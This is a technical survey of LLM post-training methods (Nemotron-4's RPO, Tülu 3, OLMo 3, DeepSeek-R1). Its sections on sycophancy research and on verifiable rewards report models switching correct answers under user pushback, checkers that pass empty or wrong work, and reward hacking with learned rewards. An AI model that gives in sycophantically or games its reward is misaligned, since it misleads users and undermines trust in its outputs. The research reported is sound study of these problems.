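Nvidia trained its reward model to predict five ratings for each response (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) rather than which of two responses people preferred. A weighted sum of the ratings gives the reward. Nvidia found that such models were better than pairwise ones at separating real helpfulness from features such as length. The separate verbosity rating makes this easier because a developer can choose how much length should count.

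The Nemotron-4 340B reward model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. It scored only 67.4% on a group of older preference datasets, probably because Nvidia had not trained on them.

Nvidia labeled its synthetic preference pairs in several ways. For mathematics problems it compared answers with the known solution, and for instructions about format it checked responses with a program. Most prompts had no such check, so at first an LLM judge compared the two responses twice, once in each order, and Nvidia kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. It later switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, while the LLM judge was right on 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

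### From two SFT stages to RPO

Supervised fine-tuning had two stages, because Nvidia could not find a single data mixture that worked for all coding tasks without harming other skills. The first used about 800,000 code examples. The second used 200,000 examples of many kinds, including 2% of the first stage's code-generation examples to limit forgetting.

Nvidia then ran DPO on 160,000 preference pairs. It found that the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, even when the chosen ones were good. Like Meta, it added an SFT term on the chosen response, but with a much smaller weight, between 0.00001 and 0.001.

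Nvidia also objected to DPO's use of only the order of two responses. If the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, DPO still keeps pushing them apart, and the policy unlearns a good response. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) gives the policy a target gap instead. Let $a$ be the gap between the policy's implicit rewards, as in DPO, and $b$ the gap between the reward model's scores, multiplied by a constant η:

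$$a = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad b = \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss for the pair is then

$$\text{loss} = \sigma(b) \log \frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big) \log \frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

Here σ turns each gap into a preference probability, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two probabilities. It is zero when $a = b$. Suppose the policy's gap is 0.5. If the reward model's gap is also 0.5, the RPO loss is zero and training leaves the policy's gap unchanged, whereas DPO's loss would be 0.47 and would widen the gap. If the reward model's gap is 2, the RPO loss is 0.17 and training widens the policy's gap. If the policy's gap is larger than the reward model's, training narrows it.

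The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is $\sigma(a) - 1$ for DPO and $\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)$ for RPO. DPO therefore pushes $\sigma(a)$, the probability that the chosen response wins, toward 1, while RPO pushes it toward $\sigma(b)$, the probability that the reward model implies. This makes RPO depend more on the reward model's scores being well calibrated.

Nvidia set η to 1 and ran RPO three times on a dataset of 300,000 pairs. Each run started from the previous checkpoint and also used it as the reference model, so the policy could move further from the original SFT model each time. The table shows the scores after each stage.

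| Stage | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code SFT | 6.79 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
| General SFT | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, first run | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, second run | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, third run | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

DPO changed little, while the first RPO run raised IFEval by 16.5 points. The new loss may explain only part of this gain, because RPO also used nearly twice as many pairs, with less strict filtering, and Nvidia reports no run of DPO on the same data. Nvidia also built some of its prompts from IFEval's instruction templates and took others from the GSM8K training set, so gains on those two benchmarks partly reflect training on similar tasks. Later RPO runs brought smaller and less regular improvements, with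 HumanEval scores falling before they rose.

### Had a standard recipe emerged?

In August 2024, Lambert argued in Interconnects that these reports had revealed a new default recipe for RLHF. He based it on four assumptions: synthetic data can be better than human data, especially for demonstrations on hard tasks; RLHF scales much further than instruction tuning; the best model takes several rounds of training and generation; and data filtering matters most. His evidence was Llama 3.1, Nemotron-4, Apple's report on the foundation models behind Apple Intelligence and, "to some extent", Google's Gemma 2. The report on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 came out that December, so its recipe offers a test of his argument.

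| Recipe | Repetition | Source of preferences | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Six rounds with new human comparisons | People | DPO |
| Nemotron-4 | New data from stronger models | Mostly a reward model and answer checks | DPO, then RPO |
| Apple | Several rounds | People, with ratings of separate attributes | Online reinforcement learning |
| Gemma 2 | One pass | Labelled English comparisons | RLHF with a large reward model |
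| Qwen2.5 | An offline stage, then an online one | Prepared data, then a reward model | Offline, then online reinforcement learning |

The recipes are most alike in their data. Meta and Nvidia replaced nearly all human demonstrations with model-written ones, and Apple did so in some domains. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that a larger teacher model generated most of the SFT responses, and that Google also trained the student to match the teacher on text the student had written. Filtering is equally common. According to Lambert, Apple called data quality the key to its models' success. It tested each component of its SFT mixture by changing that component's share and retraining. Because the best SFT model is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning, Apple also estimated how much each candidate could improve by using a reward model to pick the best of several samples from it.

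Fewer recipes use repeated rounds, and "round" can mean different things. Lambert counts six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nemotron-4. Meta collected new human comparisons for each of its six, but Nemotron's four are one DPO run and three RPO runs, and the three RPO runs, as Nvidia describes them, share one dataset. Google describes one pass for Gemma 2, yet the 27-billion-parameter version earned an Elo rating of 1218 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, against 1206 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. That gap implies a win rate of only about 52%, and the base models differ, but the result shows that a chat model could be competitive without six rounds.

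The claim that RLHF scales further than instruction tuning is harder to support from these reports, since both forms of training were growing. Nvidia used about a million SFT examples and fewer than half a million preference pairs. Alibaba's SFT set grew from just over 500,000 examples in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) to millions in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

The recipes diverged most in their preference training. Apple combined rejection sampling with an online algorithm that Lambert calls leave-one-out mirror descent. Leave-one-out methods compare each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Google used a reward model about ten times the size of the policy. Alibaba reserved its offline stage for skills such as reasoning and factuality, which were hard to score with its reward model, and then used the reward model online for qualities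 such as helpfulness and conciseness. The preference labels also came from different sources, and Nemotron-4's cheaper labels may have made it weaker. Lambert notes that people did not generally consider Nemotron-4 as strong a fine-tune as Llama 3.1, although the two also had different base models.

Lambert did not think the choice of optimiser should count against his claim, since he saw that choice as mostly a matter of simplicity for young teams. But he also expected that methods derived from PPO could ultimately perform better than DPO. If so, developers who agreed on data could still get quite different results. The reports support a narrower claim than his, that developers had converged on how to produce and filter training data but not on how to learn from preferences. In their 2026 survey, Lambert and Timbers divide the recipes of 2024 into open ones, which ran SFT, DPO and then reinforcement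 learning with verifiable rewards, and closed ones, which had many stages of RLHF.

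## Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 (2024–2025): published recipes with each stage tested

The open recipe of SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied the recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Ai2 then used it on its own base models, first for OLMo 2 and then, in late 2025, for OLMo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the OLMo 2 version, which adopted Tülu 3's practices and extended the RLVR stage.

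Ai2 published the post-training data, the code and a checkpoint after each stage. If a behavior is rare in the SFT checkpoint but common in the DPO checkpoint, other researchers can look for the cause in the DPO data and retrain on part of it. Ai2 also released the pretraining data for OLMo 3, which Meta has never done for Llama.

Several groups have used the checkpoints this way. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares stages of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers also released intermediate checkpoints.

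### Tülu 3's prompts and supervised data

Ai2 first chose the skills it wanted to improve, including mathematics, coding, precise instruction-following, knowledge and safety, and selected a benchmark for each. It then gathered prompts from public datasets and looked for gaps. To fill them, it had GPT-4o write new prompts from the point of view of many invented people, such as a chemist or a machine operator. Without these personas, a model asked for thousands of mathematics problems tends to repeat itself.

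Public prompt collections often contain benchmark questions, so the team searched its training data for the test sets. It counted a test question as leaked if eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training example covered more than half of the question's tokens. If more than 2% of a benchmark's questions had leaked into a dataset, the team removed the offending examples or dropped the dataset. It also set aside a second group of benchmarks and did not look at them until development was over.

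The final SFT mixture had 939,344 examples, about three times as many as Tülu 2's. Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with one part of the mixture missing at a time to see what the parts contributed. The average score covers twelve benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length.

| Data removed | Average | Score that fell most |
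|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | – |
| WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2, 12.4 → 7.5 |
| Persona-based data | 58.6 | IFEval, 72.8 → 53.6 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | GSM8K, 76.2 → 64.1 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | Safety tests, 93.1 → 74.7 |

Each part of the training mixture mostly affected the skill it targeted. Removing the safety data, for instance, hardly changed the model's mathematics and knowledge scores. This let the developers build the mixture piece by piece, but it also means that an average benchmark score partly depends on which skills they chose to include.

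### Preference pairs and length-normalised DPO

For the second stage, the team adapted UltraFeedback's method, using GPT-4o to rate the answers, and paired the top-rated answer to each prompt with a lower-rated one. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 270,000 of these pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 335,000.

Unlike Zephyr and Tülu 2, Tülu 3 took some of the responses in its preference pairs from its own SFT model, so DPO could lower the probability of mistakes the model actually made. Adding these on-policy responses raised the average score compared with using pairs written entirely by other models. The SFT model generated them once, before DPO began, so they became less on-policy as training went on. Meta had repeated the cycle of sampling responses and training on them, but Ai2 did not.

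Other experiments compared ways of building the preference data. Adding distinct prompts improved the results, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. Prompts that had not appeared in the SFT data worked slightly better than reused ones, and a mixture of the two worked best. Persona-based preference pairs helped with instruction-following but not with mathematics or code, perhaps because GPT-4o's ratings are less reliable when the better answer is the one with the correct calculation.

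Ai2 also changed the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO adds up log-ratios over a whole response, so a long response can produce a large implicit reward from a tiny change at each token. Length-normalised DPO divides by the number of tokens, written $|y|$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

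If training makes every token of a chosen response about 1% more likely, the log-ratio is about 0.01 per token. With ordinary DPO and β = 0.1, the implicit reward is then 0.1 for a 100-token response and 1.0 for a 1,000-token response. With the normalised loss and Tülu 3's β of 5, it is 0.05 for both. The two β values are on different scales because the normalised loss divides by response length. For a 500-token response, Tülu 3's β is equivalent to 0.01 in ordinary DPO, which constrains the model less tightly to the reference model than Zephyr's 0.1.

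In tests on UltraFeedback, the normalised version of DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO, PPO and SimPO (another preference method). The team tried a different set of learning rates and numbers of epochs for each algorithm, so the results are better evidence of which setup worked best for them than of which loss is best.

### Rewards from a checker

The third stage goes back to reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a program. Earlier researchers had already trained models on whether their answers were correct. Lambert and colleagues gave the approach the name RLVR and made it the last stage of a general assistant's training. The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

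$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the checker accepts the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a mathematics problem, the checker needs only the known answer. For example, a problem might be to calculate a baker's weekly earnings if she sells 12 loaves every day at $3 each. The policy writes out its working, and the checker extracts the final number and compares it with 252. A response ending in 252 gets 10 points, and one ending in 36 gets 0, even if its only mistake is failing to multiply by 7. The checker ignores the working, so a response that reaches 252 through two errors that cancel out also gets 10.

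Instructions need a different checker for each type of constraint. If a prompt asks for a description of the water cycle in exactly three paragraphs without commas, one function counts the paragraphs and another searches for commas. Neither function checks the content, so three comma-free paragraphs of nonsense would pass. RLVR can therefore still lead to over-optimisation, though on mathematics problems it is much harder to get the reward without solving the task.

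Of the 29,946 prompts, 7,473 came from the training set of GSM8K and 7,500 from that of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The other 14,973 combined instructions from Tülu 2's data with the kinds of constraints used in IFEval. Every prompt therefore drew on a benchmark's training set or constraint types, which matters when interpreting scores on those three benchmarks.

Ai2 optimised the policy with PPO and kept the KL penalty. It used a reward model only to initialise the value function. Adding the reward model's score to the checker's reward made the results worse. When Ai2 started RLVR from the SFT model instead of the DPO model, training rewards were similar, but the model did worse on the test questions.

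### What each stage added to Tülu 3

The table gives average scores after each stage, with Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants for comparison. The averages cover twelve benchmarks for the two smaller models and ten for the largest.

| Size | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

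(The SFT average for the 8-billion-parameter model differs slightly from the 60.1 in the data experiments because of a different MMLU score.)

DPO contributed much more than RLVR at every size. At 8 billion parameters, DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4 to 33.5, MATH from 31.5 to 42.0 and IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1. RLVR then raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH to 43.7 and IFEval to 82.4, the three benchmarks it had trained for. Most other scores changed by no more than a point. The safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after DPO and to 85.5 after RLVR.

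RLVR seems to have helped more at 405 billion parameters, although the team used only the MATH problems at this size. The MATH score rose 7.4 points, from 59.9 to 67.3, compared with gains of 1.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.7 at 70 billion. However, DPO had just lowered the score from 63.4, so nearly half of the gain recovered that loss. The team also tuned the 405B run much less than the smaller ones, because each experiment took hundreds of GPUs.

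The last column gives a fairer comparison of recipes than most, because Meta's assistants were trained from the same base models as Tülu 3. Tülu 3 matched or beat them on Ai2's benchmark average, although Ai2 collected no new human comparisons and Meta had collected them in six rounds. Part of the lead comes from safety, where the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 85.5 and Llama 75.2. Without safety, the gap at that size shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.9. Ai2 also chose the benchmarks and developed its data against them, which Meta had no chance to do. A low score on these safety tests may also reflect a different policy on refusals. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that scores at this level didn't require new human preference data.

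### OLMo 3: three branches from one base model

*Tülu 3* could not describe its base models' pretraining data, because Meta had not published it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started from base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that Ai2 had trained on about 6 trillion tokens. After this main pretraining, Ai2 trained them on 100 billion tokens of selected material, which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, in a stage called "midtraining". The OLMo 3 base models had therefore been trained on examples of assistant-like behaviour before post-training began, unlike GPT-3.

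The post-training then divides into three branches.

| Branch | Starting point | Stages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Base model | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Writes out its reasoning before answering |
| Instruct | Think's SFT checkpoint (at 7B) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Short, direct answers and use of tools |
| RL-Zero | Base model (7B only) | Reinforcement learning | Research on what reinforcement learning does alone |

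The Instruct branch is not fully independent of the Think branch. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* explains that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model starts from weights already trained on long reasoning, then trains on about 2.2 million examples without it. Some of the responses in those examples come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Comparing the finished Instruct and Think models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on reasoning.

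Ai2 built RL-Zero because other groups had studied RLVR mostly on open-weight models with unknown pretraining data, which made their results hard to interpret. If that data includes the benchmark questions, reinforcement learning can seem to teach a skill when it only brings out memorised answers, and even a meaningless reward may raise scores. Ai2 knew what OLMo 3 had been trained on, so it could remove any RL prompts that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining text. It released separate RL-Zero versions trained on mathematics, code, instruction-following and a general mixture.

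### Delta learning

OLMo 3 departed most from Tülu 3 in its preference data. UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 used a strong model to judge each answer. OLMo 3 instead followed *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when the better one is weak. For each prompt, a larger model writes the chosen response and a smaller model writes the rejected one, so no judge is needed to label them.

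The idea relies on DPO learning from the difference between two responses. If a student model would score 60 for quality and the pair's responses score 40 and 20, fine-tuning on the better response would pull the student down towards 40. DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the better response from the worse one, such as fewer errors or a clearer order, and this may improve even a model that already scores 60. In the paper's main test, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model was trained on pairs written by models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. It performed about as well as it did after Tülu 3's own preference stage, which relied on GPT-4o.

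For OLMo 3's preference data, Ai2 took the chosen responses from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a far larger model than the 7-billion-parameter student, and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Ai2 paired these models for the contrast between their responses, and Ettinger and colleagues say that training on this contrast improved the student's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could.

The preference set for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model has 260,000 pairs in three parts:

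- 125,000 delta-learning pairs from the two Qwen3 models.
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 open models.
- 10,000 pairs of conversations with several turns, half of them with synthetic context and half produced by a model talking to itself.

Ai2 also adjusted the pairs to favour concise answers, since preference training had lengthened Tülu 2's responses.

### Changes to reinforcement learning, and the gains

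For the last stage of OLMo 3's training, Ai2 dropped the KL penalty and replaced PPO with a variant of GRPO, which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the comparison gives no training signal, so the training code discards that prompt and samples others to fill the batch. The 7-billion-parameter Think model trained on about 105,000 prompts, more than three times as many as Tülu 3.

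OLMo 3's rewards also cover more kinds of tasks than Tülu 3's did. For code, the reward comes from running the policy's programs against tests. In general chat, no checker can decide whether an answer is right, so an LLM judge scores it. This part of the stage is closer to earlier RLHF than to RLVR.

Ettinger and colleagues report that all three stages improved the Think models. They later continued the 32-billion-parameter model's best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which improved the model further and produced OLMo 3.1 Think. This extension alone took about 11% as much GPU time as training the base model, whereas PPO for the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6% as much compute as training GPT-3.

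| Benchmark | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | 85.8 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 37.2 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

The base model accounts for only part of the improvement in mathematics from OLMo 2 to OLMo 3.1. The two 32-billion-parameter base models scored 31.0 and 43.8 on MATH, a difference of about 13 points, while the finished models were 47 points apart. OLMo 3.1 was worse than OLMo 2 at recalling obscure facts. Qwen 3, which was trained on about six times as much data as OLMo 3.1, did slightly better than it on knowledge and clearly better on programming.

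In the Instruct branch, the stages after SFT added little to the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test that allowed only very short answers to MMLU questions. The model scored 56.3% after SFT, 57.5% after DPO and 58.0% at the end. Over the same stages, the share of responses with no readable answer fell from 1.9% to almost zero, so most of the gain could come from answering in the right format.

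### Tracing sycophancy to a stage

Those figures come from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which studies models' tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects, a fault that benchmark averages did not reveal. The researchers asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then challenged its answer, for example with "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." They used 11 such challenges, none of which offered a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. All 49 models and checkpoints in the study had answered these questions correctly at first, so a model's rate could not be higher simply because it had started with more wrong answers.

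OLMo 3 7B Instruct switched its answer under pressure 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. It is unsurprising that RLVR did not lower the rate, since its checker marks single answers and does not reward the model for standing by them.

To find out which preference data was responsible, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on different sets of pairs.

| SFT model | Preference data | Switched to a wrong answer (%) |
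|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | None | 12.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Full set | 31.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Delta-learning pairs only | 38.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Delta-learning pairs, labels reversed | 0.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | None | 11.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3's own pairs | 7.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3's prompts, delta-learning responses | 27.0 |

The GPT-judged pairs did less harm than the full set but still raised the rate above the SFT model's. Only two sets lowered it. One was Tülu 3's own preference data, in which GPT-4o had judged answers from many models, and RLVR then reduced the rate a little more, to 5.3%. The other was the reversed set, but it is no remedy, because teaching the student to prefer the 0.6-billion-parameter model's answers also cut its MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%. (Some of that fall came from long answers that ran into the length limit.)

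Both of Tülu 3's DPO runs used the same prompts, so the change from 7.0% to 27.0% must come from the responses. Yet the pairs contain almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 11 of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and the chosen response never wrongly gives in. In general, chosen responses agreed with the user's views no more often than rejected ones did. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most linked to the behaviour made little difference, while training on a random 75,000 of the delta-learning pairs was enough to bring the rate to 31.1%.

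The researchers attribute this to DPO amplifying the difference between the two teachers. Qwen3-32B switched answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. A student that imitated the larger model would end up near 13.6%, but one that learns to move away from the smaller model and towards the larger can switch far more often than either, as this student did. Six other methods that learn from good and bad examples raised the rate at least as much as DPO. SFT on only the chosen responses raised it to 21.3%. Across 15 pairs of teachers from the same model families, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' switching rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

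The individual results fit this account less well than the correlation suggests. Qwen3-14B switched answers slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so choosing its responses over the smaller model's should have lowered the student's rate. Instead, the rate rose to 24.5%, and with the labels reversed it fell to 6.6%. Some other difference between the larger and smaller Qwen3 models may explain this. With two OLMo 2 teachers, the student instead became more sycophantic when the chosen responses came from the smaller, more sycophantic model.

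DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to yield to vague objections, but the model already yielded to specific ones before any preference training. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the finished model 94.5%. The researchers trained only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them only on factual multiple-choice questions. They suggest drawing both chosen and rejected responses from a varied pool of models, as Tülu 3 did, so that no single pair of teachers determines what the student learns.

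## DeepSeek-R1 (2025): reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning with a checker was a short final stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it the main part of post-training. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data. The company described the method that September in the Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

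### GRPO: comparing a response with its neighbours

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It had introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and had already used it for the general assistant in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Where PPO relies on its value function to predict the reward, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the prediction. If the policy writes $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

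$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer would get +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. Each response with the rarer outcome in a group therefore always gets an advantage of larger magnitude. Lambert explains that every token in a response receives the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token.

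The rest of the objective resembles PPO's. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability of response $y_i$ under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. Training maximises the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a right answer from the example contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so raising its probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit within that batch. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. InstructGPT instead subtracted it from the reward at every token, and Guo and colleagues argue that these deductions add up over a response and may discourage long responses.

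GRPO removes the value function, which is usually about as large as the policy. Lambert counts this as a reduction from three copies of the language model in memory to two, the policy and the reference model. When a program supplies the reward, training doesn't need a reward model either, so it uses two networks instead of InstructGPT's four. However, GRPO usually takes many more samples per prompt, such as the 16 DeepSeek used in one of its runs.

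Long reasoning also makes a value function hard to train. It has to predict the final reward from a partial response, but a model that checks its work may later contradict what it has just written. Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. In PPO, a setting called λ controls how far the advantage estimates rely on the value function's predictions. With λ at the common default of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where those intermediate predictions matter least, PPO nearly caught up. GRPO's advantage is therefore mainly that it needs less compute and less tuning.

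### R1-Zero: no demonstrations

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The base model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token (a "mixture-of-experts" design), and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they thought human examples might limit the policy. People who write out a solution often leave out the steps where they check it or abandon a bad idea.

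Rules determined DeepSeek-R1's reward. For mathematics, the training code checked the final answer, as Tülu 3's had, and gave a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek left out proofs because a program cannot easily check them. Code written by the model had to pass hidden tests, and science questions were multiple choice. A separate rule checked that the response followed the required format, which set the reasoning apart from the answer.

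R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. DeepSeek-V3, an assistant trained more conventionally from the same base model, solved 39.2%. On the hardest of the five levels of the MATH benchmark, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% over roughly 10,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

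The responses also grew longer, although training did not reward length. The researchers counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "however" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The word count rose along with accuracy on hard problems, but this does not prove that the checking was useful.

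The base model had some exposure to such reasoning before reinforcement learning. Its training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether the method needed such exposure, DeepSeek also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Copied reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the result doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones.

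Guo and colleagues also conclude that the method needs a large base model. In their early runs, a dense 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts made no meaningful gain on AIME and repeated themselves as their responses grew longer. However, their result with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that a small model can also improve if its pretraining concentrated on mathematics.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning, probably because the base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages, and then gave a final answer with no explanation. It also followed instructions badly, scoring 46.6 on IFEval, compared with 58.6 for the base model and 86.1 for DeepSeek-V3. None of its rewards covered the constraints that IFEval tests.

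### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which are learned models that score each step of the reasoning rather than only the final answer, but abandoned them. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label whether a step was correct. They also write that a model-based reward of this kind "inevitably leads to reward hacking", their term for over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have taken more compute and complicated the pipeline.

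Rewards were more reliable when they came from rules or from an LLM judge that compared the response with a known correct answer. The judge worked best when the right answer was a phrase or a sentence. Neither method works for essays, which have no reference answer to match. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* gives a similar reason for the success with mathematics and code, which is that people's preferences about text are subjective.

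A code checker is only as reliable as its tests. Programming sites such as Codeforces do not publish theirs, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write candidate tests for 7,655 problems. DeepSeek then discarded tests that correct submissions failed and selected those that caught incorrect ones.

### R1's four stages

DeepSeek then trained R1 from the same base model, using R1-Zero as a source of data. Training had four stages, which alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning.

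The first is a small round of SFT, which DeepSeek calls a cold start. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of a few thousand prompts, and the team kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly for product reasons, because users liked reasoning in the first person. They warn that this style may earn unwarranted trust, because phrases such as "I need to" reflect DeepSeek's editing rather than a humanlike mind.

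The second stage is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The full reasoning set has about 80,000 prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, reasoning drifted into mixed languages unless the model was trained with this reward. The reward made no clear difference in mathematics and slightly lowered the coding score, but that loss is small compared with the benefit of text that users can read.

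In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling. The model from the second stage answered each prompt several times, and the team kept only correct responses, using DeepSeek-V3 as a judge when rules could not check the answer. The team also removed reasoning with mixed languages or very long paragraphs. Adding general material, much of it reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data, brought the total to 804,745 examples.

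| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

General examples are 22% of the set but only about 6% of its tokens, because the reasoning examples are much longer. DeepSeek trained the original base model on this data instead of continuing from the second-stage policy. Meta had done much the same in each round of Llama 3.1.

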